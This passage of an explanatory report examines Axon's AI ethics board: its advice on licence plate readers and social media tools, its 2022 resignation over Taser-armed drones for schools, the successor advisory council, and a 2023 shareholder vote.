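That same month, Axon showed renewed interest in the idea. At TaserCon, its conference in Las Vegas, Smith announced partnerships with several drone companies and demonstrated new drone technology. The company told The Record that Taser drones in schools were an idea and a long way off. In April 2023, it described robots with "less-lethal" weapons as an early concept it wanted to explore over a longer period, according to The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023).

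The Jubitz Family Foundation, a shareholder that promotes nonviolence, proposed that Axon stop developing the drones. Axon responded with estimates based on *The Washington Post*'s database of fatal police shootings. It calculated that a better handheld Taser with a longer range could reduce these shootings by around 40%, and that police could probably have used a drone instead of lethal force in 57% of them. It estimated that the two together might avert up to 72%, about 32 percentage points more than the handheld alone. Axon did not share the analysis when The Markup asked about it, so the estimates are hard to assess.

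In July 2023 Axon bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of small drones and ground robots for police and military use. Sky-Hero already had a device that distracts people with a noise as loud as a semi-automatic rifle. That September, Axon told The Markup that it was still exploring a Taser drone but did "not have any product for purchase". It did not say whether any school district had asked for one. By April 2025 Axon was offering American police Sky-Hero's equipment for searching buildings, including an indoor drone that can fly for 18 minutes (DroneLife, 2025).

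Axon does not appear to have put a Taser drone on sale by early December 2026. In June, EFF still described it as a project Axon had paused after a backlash. Another company, Campus Guardian Angel, planned trials of drones to defend schools in Georgia and Florida in autumn 2026. Its drones can crash into a gunman or shoot irritants.

Axon has meanwhile moved much further into police drones. In November 2026 it agreed to invest $1.2 billion in Skydio, a major American supplier of drones to police. The deal will give Axon a 37% stake, according to McNabb's *Axon Invests $1.2 Billion in Skydio* (2026). It will also make Axon the exclusive distributor of Skydio's drones to police in the United States and Canada, according to Roebuck's *Axon to become exclusive distributor of Skydio drones to police* (2026).

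Nothing in those terms shows that Axon intends to arm the drones. But Skydio's chief executive, Adam Bry, had said in June that it was "ultimately misguided" for a drone maker to ban customers from particular uses. He was answering a question about the military, and EFF drew the connection to police. EFF wants legislators to prohibit all armed police drones, including those with Tasers. San Francisco's 2022 ban covers only deadly force by robots, so it would probably not stop police there from using a drone like the one Axon proposed.

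## What members and Axon said about the limits of advisory power

Axon had often followed the ethics board's advice before the drone dispute. In their resignation statement, which the Policing Project published, the nine departing members credited the board with Axon's decisions to keep face recognition out of its products, withdraw a tool for collecting social media posts, promote laws on licence plate readers and create a Community Advisory Coalition. They added that Axon had sometimes rejected their advice.

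### Advice that Axon took

Axon's social media tool, Social Media and Webpage Evidence, dates from 2020. It let the public capture a post or website and send it to the police through Axon Citizen. Board members worried about privacy, faked videos and over-policing. They also asked what would protect people who used it to submit evidence of police misconduct.

The Policing Project's *Axon AI Ethics Board releases update on recent work* says Axon disconnected the feature from Axon Citizen, while the group's shorter summary, *Axon AI Ethics Board*, says Axon discontinued it. Disconnecting it would have closed the route from the public to the police, but might have left the tool in use.

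The coalition came out of a broader argument that board members had made from the start: Axon's real customers were the communities that police serve, and it should design and market its products accordingly. Axon responded by hiring Regina Holloway, a former defence attorney who had worked for Chicago's police oversight agency and then for the Policing Project, as its first vice president of community impact. According to Axon (2022), it formed the coalition in 2021 so that community leaders could comment on its products. Axon also built the board's evaluation framework into its product development and, at the board's suggestion, trained employees on implicit bias.

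These were real concessions, but most created jobs and procedures that Axon could ignore as easily as it could ignore the board. The Markup reported that the Jubitz Family Foundation later complained that Axon had not sought meaningful input from the coalition or the vice president before announcing the school drones.

### The licence plate reader report

Axon told the board in May or June 2019 that it was planning an automated licence plate reader. A subcommittee worked on it over the summer, and the full board met in September. Axon announced the product on 23 October, and the board published its conclusions the same day in the *Second Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019).

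A plate reader photographs passing vehicles, converts each plate to text and usually stores it with the time and location. Most readers also compare the plate with a "hot list" and alert an officer to any match. Early mobile systems cost nearly $25,000 per vehicle, so most police agencies could equip only a few cars. Axon planned to add plate-reading software to its dashboard cameras, which could scan three lanes of traffic at once. An agency could then put a reader in every patrol car.

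The members found good evidence that plate readers help police find stolen cars; in one study, the increase was 140%. They found much less evidence for other benefits. In the first half of 2012, a Maryland state centre gathered more than 29 million plate reads. Only 0.2% produced a match, and 97% of the matches were for a suspended or revoked registration or an emissions violation. The other 3% came to about 1,700 matches, or one in every 17,000 reads.

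The members weighed this against the privacy of drivers whose movements end up in the databases, the largest of which held 9 billion scans. Errors could also be dangerous. Officers had held innocent people at gunpoint after false alerts. Some agencies used the readers to raise money. One vendor reportedly supplied them free to agencies that used them to collect old fines at the roadside, with an extra 25% fee going to the vendor.

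The report contains fifteen recommendations, including these:

- Police should not acquire readers without an open, democratic process.
- Hot lists should generally leave out civil infractions and warrants for unpaid fines, and agencies should be able to turn off immigration alerts.
- Officers should check the plate by eye before they stop a car.
- Axon should make the shortest workable retention period the default, and its system should log every search of stored data.
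- Vendors should not share police data or profit from fines.

The board had asked Axon to stay out of the market for face matching. It made no such request about license plate readers, although it did not endorse them or Axon's decision to sell them. By one estimate, 71% of American police agencies already used the readers in 2012, and prices were falling regardless of what Axon did. If Axon had refused to sell them, police would probably have bought them from another company. An Axon product with better controls might have raised expectations of the whole industry.

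The members knew that one company could not do this alone. They called urgently for government regulation and planned to draft a model statute. Friedman said that government, police agencies and the industry had "completely abdicated their responsibilities", according to the Policing Project (2019). EFF pointed out that it had made the same criticisms of plate readers for years, and that a body set up by a major police supplier was now making them too. Coming from that body, the criticisms carried more weight than an advocacy group could give them.

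In 2020 Axon agreed to adopt nearly all of the board's updated recommendations for Fleet 3, the company's first camera system with a license plate reader. The departing members later praised Axon for promoting legislation, but they named no bill in their statement, so it is hard to tell how much the company did.

### Advice that Axon rejected

The members did not say in their resignation statement which advice Axon had rejected. "Nearly all" implies that Axon turned down at least one of the Fleet 3 recommendations. Smith's 2019 pledge on face matching was also narrower than the commitment the board had requested. The nine members who resigned had stayed on after earlier rejections, so being overruled was not enough to make them leave.

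### What members expected from an advisory role

In 2019 the Axon AI Ethics Board argued that companies had to govern themselves to some degree because legislatures and courts are slow to react to new technology. It said that even a leading company was unlikely to have the expertise and perspective to do so alone, and that an outside board could supply them. The members did not think boards were a complete answer, since not every company could have one, so they also wanted engineers to have their own ethical checklists.

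Members also wanted Axon to consult them early and repeatedly. Timing matters more for an advisory board than for one with a veto, because a board with a veto can still stop a finished product. Advisers have to persuade the company, which is harder once it has publicly promised the product.

In their resignation statement, the members accepted that they were "advisory only", but wrote that Axon had "bypassed" its commitment to consult them. Friedman told The Markup that he had begged Smith not to go public without consulting the board, "as our operating principles required". He told The Record that the board never had a chance to explain to Smith why it had voted against the police pilot.

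Jordan-McBride had voted for the police pilot, so she cannot have resigned because Axon overrode her vote on it. Consultation was not necessarily the only issue, since she also thought the school plan was a bad idea. The statement likewise objected to the plan itself, especially its surveillance, as well as to how Axon had announced it.

Danielle Citron was less sure that the arrangement should have lasted. Before the resignations, she told Protocol that Axon had listened to the board in the past, and that perhaps the board was "not meant to be forever". She still believed that Smith sincerely wanted fewer people to die from gunshots.

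Ryan Calo, a law professor who also resigned, argued more broadly that ethics is subjective and unenforceable, so commercial interests can easily override it. "Law needs to be a backstop," he told The Markup. In a statement that the Policing Project (2023) released with the drone report, he said that residents, not industry or police, should decide what robots do in their communities.

Max Isaacs, a Policing Project lawyer who worked for the board but was not a member, called it "a very problematic concept" to rely on companies to set up boards to address the harms of their own products. He also wanted independent tests of whether those products make anyone safer.

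The board had been asking for legislation since 2019, so Calo's position was not new. Isaacs is right that a company can weaken or abolish a board it created, as Axon later did. But legislators usually learn about a product only when a company announces it, while the board heard about plate readers months earlier and Taser drones more than a year earlier. A law could have stopped Axon from selling the drone, but it would not have given outsiders such early notice.

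Three members did not resign, and they do not appear to have explained their reasons in public.

### Smith's defence of a purely advisory board

In his Reddit session on 3 June 2022, Smith defended Axon's limits on the board's authority. "The purpose of this board is to bring in police-skeptical view points," he wrote, according to Protocol. He argued that Axon already hears from police as customers, so it needed to hear from people who were more critical. If the board could govern the company, he argued, Axon would have to balance it with more members who held "pro-public safety views", which would undermine its purpose.

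There is a strong argument against giving the board a veto, because nobody had elected its members and they did not claim to represent everyone with a stake in Axon's products. The choice of members also seems to have affected the drone vote. Smith said that the former police chiefs on the board had supported the proposal, so a board with more police members might have approved the pilot. If eight people could block a weapon that might save lives, the public could reasonably ask who had given them that power. When a board only advises, the company can invite its harshest critics to join without having to answer that question.

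The members who resigned wanted Axon to consult them before it announced a plan they had never evaluated. They had not asked for a veto. Smith's argument supports them on this point. If the board existed to bring in sceptical views, Axon had good reason to hear those views before it proposed armed drones for schools.

Smith had a better answer to the complaint about consultation, writing that the drone was still an idea rather than a product and that the board "will have a say in this decision". On a narrow reading, Axon may have kept its promise to discuss risky products before launching them, because it had not launched anything and the board had already spent a year on Taser drones.

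Friedman and colleagues disagreed, saying the announcement broke Axon's promise to consult. They have the better case, because the operating principles also covered technology that Axon was only considering, and the school plan differed greatly from the police pilot. The board also had less influence after the announcement than it would have had before, because Axon had already announced delivery dates and would have had to back down publicly to take the board's advice.

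Smith also did not discuss any options between advice and a veto. Axon could, for example, have promised the board a month's notice of any announcement, or written reasons whenever it rejected a recommendation, without letting critics of the police run the company.

### Private advice, publication and resignation

Without a veto, the members had three ways to influence Axon: they could advise it privately, publish their views or resign.

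The board's private advice on plate readers worked well. Axon consulted the board months before the announcement, and many of the recommendations concerned settings and features that Axon could still change. Axon had brought Taser drones to the board even earlier, but went ahead less than three weeks after the vote. The members had time to make their case, but Smith had wanted the product for years and they could not make him delay it.

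The non-disclosure agreements limited the board's ability to put pressure on Axon by publishing, because members could not discuss unreleased products. This did not hinder the report on plate readers, since Axon announced its product the day the report came out. In their drone report, Friedman and colleagues could use only product information that Axon had already made public in press releases, statements by its leaders and patent filings. If Axon had neither agreed to a public report nor announced the project itself, the members could have told the public very little about it.

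Axon also controlled the board's page on its website. The Markup found that by September 2023 the board's reports appeared to be gone from the site, and the old web address for the ethics page led to Smith's letter about pausing the drone. The reports remained available only because the Policing Project had also published them.

Resigning had the most visible effect, but the members could do it only once. They also lost their access to what police suppliers were "thinking about producing", which they had valued as a way to help legislators, activists and police agencies prepare. While they served on the board, outsiders often attacked them for working with Axon. Friedman told The Record that people in civil liberties and racial justice groups later wrote to him that the members had been right to do the work and right to stop.

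Jennifer Lynch, EFF's surveillance litigation director, had served on the board in a personal capacity. EFF (2022) thanked the members for resigning and argued that when police are hard to hold accountable, the companies that supply them are another "pressure point". The resignations support that view, although they came during a public outcry and might have achieved less over a little-known product.

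### The Ethics and Equity Advisory Council

In September 2022 Axon set up a new panel, the Ethics and Equity Advisory Council. It announced a British branch in October, according to Axon (2022).

Axon's *Our commitment to responsible innovation* lists eight American and seven British council members. Two of the Americans have been in prison and now work on criminal justice reform, and another became a community advocate after losing her son to gun violence. In this respect, the council comes closer than the ethics board did to meeting civil rights groups' 2018 demand to include survivors of mass incarceration. It also includes academics who study technology and its effects on vulnerable people, but no specialist in surveillance law like Lynch. The British branch includes Giles Herdale, an expert on digital policing who joined the ethics board in early 2021 and did not sign the resignation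 statement.

The council reviews a limited number of early-stage products each year. Axon calls it independent, but The Markup reported that an Axon executive vice president led it, while the ethics board had an outside chair and staff. In September 2023 The Markup found no public reports from the council and no copy of its operating principles on Axon's website. Axon declined to make council members available for interviews and did not directly answer when asked whether the council was advising it on Taser drones.

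Axon released a year-end report for 2023. Axon says it replaced this for 2024 with a broader *Responsible Innovation Report*, which also covers the work of its Community Impact Team. The ethics board, by contrast, had published its conclusions, including its disagreements with the company, under its own name.

In April 2025, Axon still described its collaboration with the council as central to the Community Impact Team's work (Axon, 2025). It is unclear whether the council was still active in late 2026.

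### The 2023 shareholder vote

Some investors also tried to stop the drone. The Jubitz Family Foundation proposed ending the project, citing the concerns of former board members. It argued that the way Axon announced the plan showed a "tremendous failure" of self-governance, and that the project could harm children and expose the company to lawsuits. It also complained that Smith had not committed to following the new council's advice.

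Axon replied with its estimates of how many police shootings the drones might prevent. It promised never to build lethal drones and told investors that no organisation was better suited to developing the technology "the right way". Open MIC (2023), a shareholder advocacy group that backed the proposal, said Axon had directed investors to Smith's futuristic graphic novel for details of the plan.

Shareholders voted on the proposal at the annual meeting on 31 May 2023 (Axon, 2023). It won 13.67% of the vote, according to PRI, an investor network that tracks such resolutions. The proposal was worded as a request, so even a majority would have left the decision to Axon.
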